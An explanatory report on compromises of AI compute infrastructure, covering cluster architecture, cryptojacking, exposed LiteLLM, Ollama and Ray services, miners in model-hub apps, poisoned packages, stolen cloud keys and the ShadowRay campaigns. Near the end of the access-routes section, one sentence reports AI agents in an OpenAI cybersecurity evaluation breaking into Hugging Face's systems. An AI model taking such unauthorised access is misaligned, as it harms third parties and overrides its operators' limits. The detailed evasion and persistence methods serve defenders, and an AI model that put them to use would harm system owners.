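# Compromise of AI compute infrastructure: hijacked GPU clusters, forged data and unauthorised cryptocurrency mining

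## What is AI compute infrastructure, and what can an intruder do with it?

AI compute infrastructure consists of the accelerators, servers, networks, storage and management software that organisations use to train AI models and serve them to users. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), parallel processors that do the bulk of the arithmetic in AI. Each server is a node, and a cluster is many nodes that an operator manages as one machine. An intruder compromises this infrastructure by gaining control of any part of it without the owner's permission, for instance by stealing a researcher's login, finding an administrative page with no password, or exploiting a software flaw.

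What intruders can do next depends on which part of the cluster they enter. Clusters vary a lot, but *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a usable model that divides a supercomputer into four zones. Users log in through the access zone, administrators and scheduling software work in the management zone, the compute zone runs calculations, and the storage zone holds the data. The guide covers scientific machines as well as AI ones, but NIST's draft *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025) describes such systems as fundamental infrastructure for large-scale AI training, so the model applies to AI clusters too. The zones are less distinct in a rented cloud cluster, where the management zone may itself be a cloud service.

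### One training job, layer by layer

Suppose a researcher wants to train a language model on 64 GPUs, spread over eight nodes. She connects to a login node, usually over SSH (Secure Shell, the standard protocol for remote login), and uploads her code and training data through a data transfer node. Only the access zone connects directly to outside networks, so the operator checks her identity there. The operator then trusts her to run any code under her own account, including code she has just downloaded from the internet. Guo and colleagues note that other users of the same login nodes can see the commands she issues and the jobs she submits, and may be able to use a network port she has opened.

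Her job then goes to an orchestration framework, such as Slurm or Kubernetes, which is the software that assigns jobs to nodes. The framework finds free nodes, reserves their GPUs and launches her program on them. Because it acts on behalf of every user, it runs with privileges that no ordinary user has, and whoever takes it over gains those privileges. Duan's *Cryptojacking and Crypto Mining* lists what an administrator of a Kubernetes cluster can reach: every running service, the processes and files in every pod (Kubernetes's unit of one or more containers), and the secrets that the cluster stores. Operators therefore put the framework's scheduler in the management zone. Ordinary users can send it requests through a narrow set of commands, and only administrators can log in to the servers that run it, through extra controls such as a separate private network.

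Ray is a framework that developers use to spread a program over many machines. A Ray cluster has one head node, which runs the control processes, and any number of worker nodes. According to Ray's *Key Concepts*, the head node can also add workers automatically as demand grows. Anyone who can reach the ports of the cluster's dashboard or job-submission service can run arbitrary code on the whole cluster. Ray's *Security* documents this behaviour, stating that the software does not distinguish between "a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection" (a rootkit is malware that hides itself inside the operating system; an S3 bucket is a storage folder in Amazon's cloud). Ray also does not isolate jobs from one another. Its developers leave that to whoever provides the platform, and tell people who need isolation to run separate clusters. Since version 2.52.0, Ray has supported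 token authentication, which checks that a client holds a secret key, but the developers present it as an addition to a closed network, not a replacement for one. In the ShadowRay campaigns, intruders got in through clusters that had no closed network around them.

On each of the eight nodes, the researcher's program starts inside a container, a package that holds the program and the libraries it needs. Containers on the same node are normally isolated from each other, but they share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. The container software limits which files, network connections and system calls the program can use, and gives it access to the GPUs. The operator relies on the kernel and the container software to keep the program within these limits. The researcher has to trust whoever built the package. Guo and colleagues warn that some auditing tools cannot inspect the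 contents of containers, so vulnerable software in a package can go unnoticed.

Training begins when the GPUs load the first batches of data. The nodes constantly exchange intermediate results over a fast network that lets one machine read and write another's memory directly. This traffic can bypass the kernel, which saves time but also means that the kernel's protections do not apply to it, so the nodes have to trust each other. Data may remain in a GPU's memory after the program ends, which is a risk if the next job belongs to a different tenant (a customer or team that shares the hardware). NIST's guide recommends that operators reset the GPUs between jobs.

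The training data sits in a parallel file system, which spreads files over many storage servers so that thousands of processes can read at once. Most of these systems rely on the operating system of the node that mounts them to enforce file permissions, so a rogue machine that manages to mount the file system can ignore the permissions and gain complete control of all the data there. The job also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights (the numbers it has learned so far), sometimes first to a fast intermediate store near the nodes and then to the main file system. Checkpoints prevent a crash from destroying weeks of work, but an intruder who copies one has a copy of the model. After training, an inference server loads the final weights and answers users' requests. Operators of large clusters often do not back up user data by default because there is too much of it,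 so researchers have to keep their own copies.

Each node reports its own telemetry, including utilisation, temperature and power draw. For NVIDIA's GPUs, most monitoring tools get these readings from one piece of software on the node, the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). The management zone collects the readings together with the logs, so the operator mostly relies on data the node itself produces to know what it is doing. Many servers also have a second channel, the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that can control the server even when the server is switched off. The BMC does not depend on the main operating system, which makes it useful for checking a faulty machine. It can also install a new operating system, so operators put it on a dedicated network that only administrators may enter.

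These layers are less separate than the diagram suggests. Guo and colleagues write that often only file permissions and operating system enforcement separate one user from another, and that "root", the administrator account with full control, on one compute node may be equivalent to root on every system in the cluster. They add "depending on configuration", which is important because a well-configured cluster can confine an intruder who controls one node to that node.

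### Why intruders want these machines

Intruders who break into a supercomputer can use expensive hardware without buying it or paying for its electricity. *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026), a talk by the mathematician who led the University of Bath's response to a 2020 break-in, gives prices from that year: £1.2 million for Bath's own machine, with 3,000 processor cores; £43 million for the British national machine ARCHER, with 120,000; and £90 million for SuperMUC in Munich, with 300,000.

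Heavy use also looks normal on a training cluster. A processor running at full capacity all weekend would be suspicious on an office computer, but a cluster is meant to run that way, and even Bath's modest machine allowed jobs that ran for a week. Unfamiliar programs aren't a warning sign either, because researchers rewrite and recompile their software all the time.

Operators of these machines tend to spend on speed before security. Security tools made for single computers often work badly across thousands of nodes, and scanning petabytes of storage for malware slows everybody's jobs. Updating is also awkward because, according to Davenport, clearing a machine of running jobs can take a week or more. Bath updated its own only about once a year. He doubts that faster updates would have helped in 2020, because the attackers seem to have used a flaw that nobody had yet fixed.

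The nodes hold valuable things besides computing power. A training job needs credentials to fetch its data, and it can access the data and the checkpoints while it runs.

### Four harms from one foothold

Security engineers usually classify damage by the security property it violates. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, integrity means that nobody changes it without authorisation, and availability means that its rightful users have access when they need it. An intruder can do four kinds of harm on an AI cluster.

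| Harm | Examples on a cluster | Property it breaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diverting computing power | Mining cryptocurrency, or running the intruder's own models, on the owner's GPUs | Availability |
| Stealing data or models | Copying training data, checkpoints or stored credentials | Confidentiality |
| Forging or destroying data or models | Altering training examples, swapping or deleting a checkpoint | Integrity, and availability where something is gone |
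| Falsifying the operator's readings | Hiding a process, editing logs, reporting a busy GPU as idle | Integrity of telemetry and logs |

The match in the first row is the loosest. If a cluster has a fixed number of nodes, stolen GPU-hours make other users wait. If it rents more nodes automatically as demand rises, the owner's jobs may still run on time, and the theft may appear only on the bill.

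All four can follow from a single break-in. An intruder with root on one of the researcher's eight nodes can run a miner on its GPUs as readily as a training job. Her training data and checkpoints are already mounted there, so the intruder can copy them, and can overwrite them too unless the operator has made them read-only. The software that reports the node's load runs on the same operating system, which the intruder now controls. How far the compromise spreads beyond that node depends on the configuration. In 2020, a group called TeamTNT used a self-spreading program to mine cryptocurrency and steal cloud credentials. In a memo on the group, CERT-EU, the computer emergency team for the EU's institutions, similarly noted that access to open databases also allows data leaks, ransomware and destruction of data.

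### How mining works

Cryptojacking is mining cryptocurrency on someone else's computers without permission. Currencies such as Bitcoin and Monero keep a shared ledger of payments, and miners compete to add the next block of entries in return for a reward. To win, a miner must find a number that, together with the contents of the block, produces a hash below a target $T$. A hash is a fixed-length number that a formula computes from any input. Nobody can predict it without doing the computation, so miners have to guess. If hashes are $n$ bits long, each guess succeeds with probability of about $T/2^n$, and a machine that makes $H$ guesses per second (its hash rate) needs on average $2^n/(TH)$ seconds to find a block. The network lowers $T$ as more machines join, which keeps blocks arriving at a steady pace. A miner's expected share of the rewards equals its share of the total hash rate. This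 scheme is called proof of work. Because a small miner could wait years for one block, most small miners join a mining pool, which combines many miners' work and divides the reward by contribution.

Cryptocurrency mining suits an intruder because each guess is independent of the others. It therefore needs no training data, no fast network between nodes and little outside traffic beyond short messages to the pool, and it works on one stolen node or a thousand. The intruder does not need to know what the cluster is for or find a buyer, though the proceeds depend on the coin's price that day.

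### Before 2023

The best-known early cases involved mining on ordinary processors. Some were carried out by insiders. In February 2014, Harvard withdrew a member's access to its research computing after that person set up an operation to mine Dogecoin, a cryptocurrency, on a university research network.

Tesla's 2018 case is an early example of a single point of entry offering intruders both computing power and access to data. Hackett (2018), in *Tesla Hackers Hijacked Amazon Cloud Account to Mine Cryptocurrency*, reported that researchers at RedLock, a security startup, had found a Tesla Kubernetes console open to the internet without a password, and that somebody was already mining there. According to RedLock's description in PortSwigger's *Hackers infiltrated electric car giant’s cloud environment*, the miner ran in one of Tesla's pods, and a pod also exposed credentials for Tesla's Amazon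 account, where a storage bucket held vehicle telemetry. The miners kept their processor use low, apparently on purpose, and hid their internet addresses behind a commercial content-delivery service. RedLock did not know how much they had mined or for how long, and it is unclear whether they opened the bucket. Tesla said that the impact seemed limited to test cars used by its engineers, and that it had found no sign of harm to customers' privacy.

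In May 2020, at least a dozen supercomputers across Europe shut down after intruders logged in over SSH with stolen credentials, according to the BBC's *Europe's supercomputers hijacked by attackers for crypto mining*. The security team of EGI, a European federation of research computing centres, warned that a group was moving from one victim to the next to mine cryptocurrency. The group could do this because researchers hold accounts at several centres and log in with key files, which some leave without a passphrase. Davenport points out that a user's SSH settings also list the other machines the user visits and how to reach them. Administrators cannot check whether a visiting user's key is properly protected where it is stored.

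The mining is much less certain than headlines suggested. The University of Edinburgh, which runs ARCHER, said reports that its incident involved mining were incorrect, in a statement added to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). On 20 May, EGI (2020) wrote of mining malware "in some instances", and SecurityWeek noted that the team's alert covered two incidents that "may or may not be correlated". Davenport and others suspect that the mining was camouflage. A warning that circulated among British centres listed one tool for gaining root and another that was probably a kit for manipulating log files, both of which a careful intruder might use whether or not they were mining. Some centres probably did have miners, but nobody has shown publicly what the attackers wanted from the rest. Bath found signs of preparation on its machine but no evidence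 of whether anything had been taken. It returned the machine to service on 22 May, nine days after shutting it down, still without knowing how the intruders had gained root.

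## How do attackers get in?

The intruders of 2020 logged in with researchers' own credentials. Companies have since put a lot of new AI software on the internet, which has given intruders more ways in. They can attack a publicly accessible service, publish a malicious application on a model hub, poison a software package, use a stolen cloud key, or abuse access they already have. Attackers can also combine these routes, as one apparently did in October 2026 by going from an exposed service to a poisoned package to stolen cloud keys.

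### Services exposed to the internet

An AI service listens for requests on a network port. If the service requires no password, or mishandles some kind of request, an intruder who can reach the port can often make it run any program they choose. Finding such services takes little skill, because each product has a default port and a scanner can try that port on many internet addresses. Intruders have found open Ray clusters on the internet.

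PoeLLM, malware active since April 2026, has infected more than 3,400 servers, mostly in the US and Western Europe, according to Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers*. Black Lotus Labs, the security research team at network operator Lumen, traced the infections. Most of the servers seemed to be running vulnerable versions of open-source AI services such as LiteLLM and Ollama. LiteLLM is a gateway that receives all of a company's requests and passes them to many different language models. Ollama is an inference server that runs downloadable models on the owner's hardware. PoeLLM also infected hundreds of servers running Gotenberg, which converts documents to PDF, or Gitea, which hosts source code.

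The PoeLLM malware spreads by using infected servers to find and attack new ones. From May, the attacker scanned mainly for the default ports of Gotenberg and LiteLLM. When a scan found a vulnerable server, another machine sent it a crafted request that made it download PoeLLM. The infected server then ran two mining programs, XMRig and Iron, connected to Kryptex, a Russian mining pool, and gave the attacker a remote command line. It also began scanning for new victims, which led to the campaign's discovery. In early June, Lumen's team was investigating a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, a gateway appliance for companies, when they saw a hacked appliance contact an unfamiliar server and then scan for other vulnerable devices.

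Machines infected with the PoeLLM malware find their control server through a poem on GitHub. The malware takes four words from fixed places in the poem and looks each one up in a built-in dictionary to get the four numbers of an IP address. The attacker has edited the poem 11 times, and each edit moved the victims to a new server without any change to the malware, so blocking a single address achieves little. But the attacker has never changed the decoding method, so researchers who have reverse-engineered the malware can also read each new address.

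The botnet was much smaller at any one time than the total of 3,400 suggests. Ankura (2026), a consultancy that summarised Lumen's findings, put the peak at about 800 active systems a day. The total is also not a count of hijacked GPUs, because LiteLLM only forwards requests, which takes no GPU, and XMRig can mine on ordinary processors.

The PoeLLM malware probably entered LiteLLM servers through the flaw CVE-2026-42271, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*. LiteLLM can connect models to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol standard. Some of these tools run as programs on the same machine as LiteLLM, so their settings include the command that starts them. Two of LiteLLM's functions let users test these settings before saving them. According to *CVE-2026-42271* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database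 of software flaws, LiteLLM ran whatever command the settings contained, with its own privileges, for anyone who had a valid LiteLLM key, without checking whether the key belonged to an administrator. Versions from 1.74.2 up to, but not including, 1.83.7 had the flaw.

*Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, describes the fix under a related catalogue number. Only administrators can now use the two test functions, and the gateway starts only programs on a short list of approved launchers. The list includes Python and Docker, which can run almost anything, so the administrator check probably provides most of the protection.

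Dholakia and Jaffer stressed that exploiting the flaw requires a valid key. This makes PoeLLM's success somewhat puzzling, since a scanner that works through strangers' servers wouldn't normally have their keys. A possible explanation came in June, when the security company Horizon3.ai showed that a second flaw, in a web framework called Starlette that LiteLLM uses, let an attacker skip the key check. The Hacker News (2026) reported this when CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the LiteLLM flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use. It was then unclear whether attackers were combining the two. Ankura writes that PoeLLM does combine them, but Tom's Hardware, also reporting on Lumen's findings, mentions only the LiteLLM flaw. Lumen did not explain how the malware got into Ollama, Gotenberg or Gitea.

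LiteLLM's fix had been available since April, before the broad scanning began, so updating promptly would probably have kept PoeLLM out of many of these servers. But operators sometimes have very little time to update. The Hacker News reported that attackers were exploiting another LiteLLM flaw, which let them tamper with database queries, within 36 hours after it became public.

Ollama is not exposed to the internet by default, but many owners expose their servers, and attackers look for them. The security company Akamai runs a honeypot, a decoy server that imitates a language model service and records what visitors try. One visitor used the function that creates new models to ask the model to download and run an installer. A second attempt hid the same kind of instruction in a template for a custom model. The installer fetched a custom-built program, ran it from memory, and deleted the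 file.

When Akamai's researchers ran the program, it unpacked XMRig and a second program that relays the mining traffic. A miner normally connects straight to its pool, so defenders can block the addresses of known pools. Here the miner connected only to the relay on the same machine, which passed the traffic on through a peer-to-peer network, where there is no single address to block. The malware gave its processes names that resemble parts of the Linux kernel and limited the miner to half of the processor's capacity, so that the process list and the load would look normal. It also scheduled a check every 15 minutes that restarted the miner if it had stopped.

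This last step should work only if the owner has made the mistake of running Ollama as root, which isn't necessary. Akamai found that the malware runs commands as the account that owns Ollama but puts its restart check in root's schedule. The case comes from a decoy, so it is good evidence of what attackers try, but not of how many real Ollama servers would have run the installer.

### Malicious applications on model hubs

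A model hub is a website where people share trained models. The larger hubs also host applications that let visitors use a model through a web page without installing anything. Each application runs a stranger's code in a container, often with a GPU. If the author hides a cryptocurrency miner in that code, he doesn't have to break in, because the platform or the user starts the program for him.

Who loses money to a hidden cryptocurrency miner depends on who pays for the hardware. On the hub Replicate, users pay for the time an application runs, so a hidden miner adds to their bills. On Hugging Face, the developer usually pays, so a developer who hides a miner in an application gains little from running it there. But the miner can also run on the machines the platform uses to build the application, or on the computer of anyone who downloads and runs it.

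Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) searched for such applications in *Your Space is My Zone*, which they describe as the first systematic security study of this ecosystem. Their data, from September 2024 to December 2025, covered 972,546 public applications: 938,602 from Hugging Face, 25,340 from Replicate and 8,604 from ModelScope, a Chinese hub. Their tool, Insightor, downloaded the source code, descriptive data and container images where available. It then applied predefined rules for the various threats, and for some of them it also traced how data moves through the code. For malicious code in general, the researchers used an existing scanner, GuardDog.

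Researchers found mining code in 43 applications, or about one in 22,600. Of these, 42 were on Hugging Face and one was on Replicate. ModelScope had none, but at Hugging Face's rate its 8,604 applications would be expected to include only about 0.4 with mining code. The absence is therefore very little evidence that ModelScope is protected by restricting developers to official base images, whereas Hugging Face lets them build on any image.

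The authors of the 43 applications used several kinds of concealment:

- Some mined while the platform was still building the container, before any monitoring of the running application could begin.
- Some gave the miner the name of a program that belongs on an AI server, such as Python or Jupyter, or downloaded it only after the application had started.
- Others kept the source code clean and put the miner in the container image, or moved telltale settings such as the wallet address into environment variables, which are stored outside the code.
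- Some used tools that hide a running process from the list of processes.

The one on Replicate was presented as an image enlarger, although its author had put "miner" in its name. It ran on NVIDIA A100s, a type of data-centre GPU, and came with a tool for hiding processes. Anyone who used it on Replicate would have paid for the mining by the second or minute, while a downloaded copy would have mined on the user's own GPU.

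The true number is probably higher than 43, because Gu and colleagues could examine only public applications, and a scanner may find nothing suspicious in an application that downloads its miner later. They tested the accuracy of their searches for leaked secrets and unsafe handling of user input, but not of their search for mining code.

Copying applications can spread malicious code further. With GuardDog's help, the researchers found 27 applications with backdoors, hidden ways for an outsider to run code. Some had been online for over a year, and a second account had duplicated one of them, including its backdoor. Hugging Face users had openly duplicated 23,533 applications. When people train a model through someone else's application on Replicate, the platform automatically gives them a copy of the application's source code without explicitly telling them. The researchers reported the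 27 backdoored applications to the platforms, which had removed eight by the time of the paper.

Attackers can also get in through flaws in legitimate applications. Insightor flagged 1,442 places where a visitor's input might run as a command. Researchers checked 300 of these by hand and confirmed 83, which suggests about 400 real flaws in total if that sample is representative. A further 139,475 applications used versions of Gradio, a popular toolkit for building their web pages, with at least one known flaw that can allow outsiders to run code. This count is a much less reliable guide to how many applications are exploitable, because it is based only on version numbers, and the researchers don't claim that every such application is exploitable.

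### Poisoned software packages

Python programmers download packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), and those packages often install others. An attacker who can publish a new version of a popular package under its real name can run code on every machine that installs that version, including machines behind a firewall that attackers can't scan from outside.

In December 2024, an attacker poisoned a release of Ultralytics, a computer-vision library that had almost 60 million downloads. According to Schneier on Security's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024), the release contained code that downloaded XMRig, a cryptocurrency miner. The project published its releases through GitHub Actions, a service that runs build scripts automatically. The attacker exploited a known weakness in one of those scripts that let outsiders insert their own commands, and did not need a flaw in PyPI. According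 to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attacker later compromised the project's publishing token, the secret that authorises uploads in the project's name.

The attack continued after the first poisoned version was removed. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), that version appeared on the evening of 4 December and stayed up for about 12 hours. A second appeared three and a half hours after the first was removed and stayed up for an hour. On 7 December the attacker uploaded two more directly to PyPI, bypassing GitHub Actions, so fixing the build script would not have stopped them. The number of machines that mined cryptocurrency is uncertain, although Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, thought it could be substantial.

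Attackers poisoned LiteLLM's package twice in 2026, both times to steal credentials. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* describes the first attack, on 24 March. The researcher Callum McMahon found that versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 had no matching release in the project's public code. The malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and Kubernetes settings, sent them to an outside server, and spread across Kubernetes clusters. It was discovered by accident when the package crashed inside a code editor.

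The scale became clearer in August, when Hudson Rock, a security company, linked a 153-gigabyte archive from the theft to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). In TechRadar's *'This is a first for us'*, Lumen's researchers compare the roughly 2,500 victims of this attack with the more than 3,000 of PoeLLM. The two figures are not directly comparable, because PoeLLM's victims are individual servers, while Hudson Rock counted domains, and one company may have lost keys to many machines.

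The second attack, on 21 October, started with an internal copy of LiteLLM's gateway that its developers had exposed to the internet. They later found an unexpected user account in it. They suspect that the attacker got in through a recently patched flaw but have not confirmed this. The gateway's logs contained the text of models' responses. The developers had seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sometimes include a user's GitHub token in a response, so the logs could hold working tokens. They believe that the attacker used tokens from the logs to act as three of LiteLLM's engineers. One engineer's account changed the release process and started a release, and the second approved it. Requiring a second person to approve each release gives no protection when the attacker controls both accounts. The third engineer's account deleted records of what had happened.

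The poisoned version of LiteLLM was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and the matching container images were available for about two and a half hours. Even that short a window matters because the package is downloaded about 23 million times a week, according to an estimate by the security company Socket. The attacker had put the malicious code in files that Python reads whenever it starts, so it ran even if the application never used LiteLLM. Moving to a clean version removes the code but doesn't protect keys it has already copied. A researcher at another company, Aikido, therefore advised everyone who had installed the bad version to replace all their credentials.

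### Stolen cloud credentials

Cloud customers' programs use keys to rent machines, read storage and call language models. The cloud provider generally carries out any request made with a valid key if the account's permissions allow it. Someone who steals a key with the right permissions can therefore start new GPU machines in the victim's name, mine cryptocurrency on them and leave the victim with the bill. The victim's existing machines keep working normally, and monitoring software installed on them won't detect the new ones. The thief may instead use the account's language models or sell access to them, which security researchers call LLMjacking.

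In the October attack on LiteLLM, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz saw the attacker begin testing stolen Amazon keys about four and a half hours after the data had left the victims' systems, Help Net Security reports. The keys came from Kubernetes nodes and from machines that build and test software. The attacker checked whether they gave access to models on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting language models, and in a few accounts went on to list users, roles and further keys. Replacing the keys the next morning would have been too late to prevent this. These observations do not establish that the attacker ran models at the victims' expense or started any GPU machines.

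Thieves can find keys without malware. Tesla's open console exposed a pair in 2018, and developers publish many by mistake. Gu and colleagues found 3,418 different secrets written directly into the code or container images of 4,846 applications. Of these secrets, 662 were RSA private keys, which can be used for logins among other things, and 145 were keys for Alibaba's cloud. An official Replicate application contained an access token for the Replicate team's Hugging Face account, and the same token appeared in the images of 76 other applications.

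Developers can leak keys even when they follow Hugging Face's instructions to store secrets in the platform's settings instead of in the code. The researchers found that a program could still print a secret to its log, and that any Hugging Face user could read the logs of public applications, even though the website showed the button for this only to the developer. Insightor flagged 936 applications that might be leaking secrets this way. Manual checks of 500 confirmed that 94 were doing so, and many of the false alarms came from programs that printed only the first few characters of a key.

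### People and programs that already have access

Insiders already have access, so they can submit a miner to a research cluster like any other job. The Dogecoin mining operation at Harvard in 2014, for example, did not require a software flaw.

Limited access can be enough for an attacker if the software doesn't enforce the limits. Before the April fix, anyone with an ordinary LiteLLM key could run commands with the gateway's privileges. A junior employee, or a contractor whose key nobody had cancelled, could have used it to try to steal the model providers' keys stored on the gateway. Some miners on model hubs also misuse access they were given. A developer who mines while Hugging Face builds his application hasn't broken in, because the platform let him use that machine, though for another purpose.

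Programs, as well as people, can misuse access. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems.

### What each route requires

| Route | What the attacker needs | Who documents it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed service | A reachable port, plus a missing password or an unpatched flaw | Lumen and Akamai describe the attacks; CISA confirms that attackers use the LiteLLM flaw |
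| Model-hub application | An account on the hub, and a platform or user that runs the program | Gu and colleagues, from a university and a security company |
| Poisoned package | Control of a project's release process or publishing token | PyPI and LiteLLM's developers, with details from security vendors |
| Stolen cloud key | A valid key with useful permissions | Wiz, for the testing of keys in October 2026 |
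| Existing access | An account, and weak limits or little supervision | Harvard, for the 2014 case |

Exposed services take the least effort to attack, because an attacker can scan the whole internet and target any that the scan finds. They are also the easiest of the five routes to close, since an internal gateway rarely needs to be reachable from everywhere. Poisoning a package takes more work. In October the attacker needed the accounts of three engineers, but could then reach machines that no scan would have found. A stolen key takes almost no effort to use, and someone who has bought or found one may never need to access the victim's servers.

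The evidence is strongest for poisoned packages, because PyPI and LiteLLM's developers described attacks on their own systems and had little to gain by doing so. For exposed services, CISA's listing confirms that attackers use the LiteLLM flaw, but not how often. Lumen is the only source for the size of PoeLLM's botnet, and the news reports repeat its figure. Akamai's case also comes from the company's own decoy. Both companies sell security services and benefit when a threat looks large, although Lumen published technical traces that operators can check against their own logs. The evidence is weakest for stolen cloud keys, because it comes from one vendor's observations of a single attack.

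## What happens when a Ray cluster is hijacked?

The best-documented hijackings of AI clusters began with an exposed Ray service that accepts jobs. Oligo, a security company, has described two waves of these attacks under the name ShadowRay. The first ran from September 2023 to March 2024, and Oligo's researchers found the second, ShadowRay 2.0, in November 2025. In both, the attackers got in without a password, because Ray ran their programs just as it runs its users' programs.

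### Why Ray runs any job it receives

Ray's scheduler splits a program into tasks and sends each task to a node with free processors or GPUs. To start work on a running cluster, a user submits a job to the head node through the same web service that displays the dashboard. A job is mainly a command that Ray executes.

Harmful Ray jobs are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones because both may download files, install software, start other programs and contact outside machines. Any check therefore has to be based on who sent the job, and the open-source version of Ray had no such check until November 2025. Saglam (2025) acknowledged this gap in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, a post on the blog of Anyscale, Ray's original developer. Anyscale's commercial service already required authentication.

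### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

The public catalogue of software flaws lists this missing check as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Ray's maintainers dispute that it is a flaw. They designed Ray for isolated networks and trusted code, and their documentation tells operators to enforce security outside the cluster, for example with a firewall. The Hacker News quotes them calling the missing check a "long-standing design decision". On this view, putting Ray on the open internet is a configuration mistake by the operator, and Ray itself needs no patch.

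Oligo's researchers accept that Ray is safe in a closed network. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) object that many users don't run it in one, and that the dispute itself makes matters worse. Administrators normally deal with a flaw by installing a version that fixes it, but no such version existed for CVE-2023-48022, so a company could install every update and still run a cluster that any stranger could use. Lumelsky and Elbaz found attackers exploiting up-to-date versions of Ray.

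The maintainers are right that Ray behaved as documented and that it has to run code to be useful, but that doesn't justify running code for anyone who asks. Ray could have required a secret key without losing any functions, and its developers added one in November 2025. Oligo has a commercial interest in the dispute because it sells software that monitors running programs, and it recommends that kind of monitoring for Ray. However, its first recommendation is a free tool from Anyscale that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet.

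### The first campaign

Oligo disclosed the first campaign in March 2024 and called it the first known attack on AI workloads in the wild. Attackers used the job interface to run cryptocurrency miners and to steal secrets and data from working AI systems.

The size of the first campaign is unclear. Lumelsky and Elbaz write in one passage that the original research found thousands of servers already compromised, and in another that it observed only thousands of exposed servers. These can be the same count only if attackers had entered nearly every exposed server. Different attackers, operating under the name IronErn440, ran the second campaign and may have been active since September 2024.

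### ShadowRay 2.0 from first probe to new victim

The evidence for the attackers' methods is unusually good. Lumelsky and Elbaz could read the jobs on compromised clusters because the dashboards the attackers used to get in also showed every job's history and output. The attackers also kept their malware on GitLab, a site for storing and sharing code, in a public repository that recorded each change they made.

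The attackers began by sending a small test job to many Ray dashboards. The job instructed each machine to contact a web address on a free service for security testers. A contact from a machine confirmed that it would run the attackers' commands, so they could list working victims without examining each server. According to Lumelsky and Elbaz, this method also helps to evade defences that look for ordinary scanning.

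The attackers then submitted larger jobs to the machines that had responded. Some jobs only collected facts about the machine, such as its operating system and the account the job ran under. Others searched for Amazon credentials or checked that the machine had at least four processor cores, a minimum the attackers later raised to eight. When a script failed because it lacked permission, the attackers could read the error message in the dashboard and send a corrected version.

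Lumelsky and Elbaz think that a language model wrote much of this code. The scripts contained long explanatory notes and pointless status messages, and one comment looked like a response to a request to suppress warnings. Their judgement is based on style, but it is plausible because people who write malware by hand rarely document it so carefully.

**Spreading through the cluster.** Ray lets a program choose which node runs a task. The attackers' script listed all the live nodes and assigned a copy of the malware to each one. The attackers needed no second software flaw or stolen password to infect worker nodes that could not be reached directly from the internet. A firewall between the internet and the workers would not have stopped the spread, because the instructions came from the cluster's own head node.

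The attackers also opened reverse shells, in which the victim's machine connects to the attacker's server and gives the attacker a command line. Many firewalls block incoming connections but allow outgoing ones, so a reverse shell often gets through. One of the attackers' shells stayed open for 22 hours. The shells connected to several servers, either because the attackers wanted backups or because more than one group was using the cluster.

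Another script counted the cluster's processor cores and GPUs and requested about 60% of them for a new job. On a cluster with 96 cores, it would have requested 57. Lumelsky and Elbaz believe the attackers left the rest free so that the owner's work would continue and nobody would investigate.

Despite this limit, several compromised clusters showed processor use of 99%, and on one with more than a thousand nodes, 60% of the cluster was running at full capacity. In that case at least, the attackers seem to have limited how much of the cluster they used rather than the load on each node.

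Some of the compromised clusters had NVIDIA A100s, which cost $3 to $4 an hour to rent. On one, 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory were in use while Ray's dashboard reported GPU utilisation of 0%. Lumelsky and Elbaz interpret this as a sign of a hidden miner, which fits the other malware on these machines. The two readings alone wouldn't prove it, because a loaded but idle model also occupies memory at 0% utilisation.

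The attackers used several methods to keep control of a machine after a restart or partial clean-up. They scheduled a task that downloaded and ran their latest script every 15 minutes, installed the miner as a system service, and added commands to a file that runs whenever a user opens a command line. On some machines they added their own SSH key to the root account, which would let them log in even after the owner had closed Ray's port.

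The 15-minute task also let the attackers update all their victims at once by changing a file on GitLab. Victims in China received a separate version that downloaded its files through services accessible there. The attackers named their programs after kernel processes, a DNS filter or Python, and encrypted the traffic to the mining pool so it resembled ordinary web browsing.

Other groups had found the same open clusters, so the attackers' scripts removed rival miners. They stopped any program with the name of a known miner and, in some versions, any program that used more than 25% of a processor. The scripts left the attackers' own miner running, identifying it by the address of its pool. They also blocked the machine's access to other mining pools and changed its firewall to keep competitors from returning.

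On a training cluster, a rule that stops every busy program can also stop the owner's jobs. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that attackers often terminated legitimate work along with rival miners. This undermines the attempt to stay hidden by taking only 60% of the resources, since an owner is more likely to notice a stopped training job than a slow one.

**Reaching credentials and models.** A job on a Ray cluster can often read whatever the other jobs can read. The attackers copied the password to a company's MySQL database from a job's settings. The password gave them full administrative control of the database, which a live application was using. Lumelsky and Elbaz also found cloud credentials, other access tokens and the weights of companies' own models on compromised machines.

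The evidence that the attackers stole models is weaker. Wiz's short summary of the campaign lists source code, models and datasets among the stolen material, but gives no evidence of its own. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that the attackers *could* have stolen the models. Their firm evidence of theft is for the database credentials.

**Attacking other sites.** The attackers also used hijacked clusters for denial-of-service attacks, which overload a server so that its real users can't reach it. Their tool opens connections to the target and keeps them occupied until the target can't handle any more. They aimed at least one attack at a port that mining pools commonly use, so the target may have been a competitor's pool. Lumelsky and Elbaz also suggest that the attackers could rent out this capacity, but report no customers.

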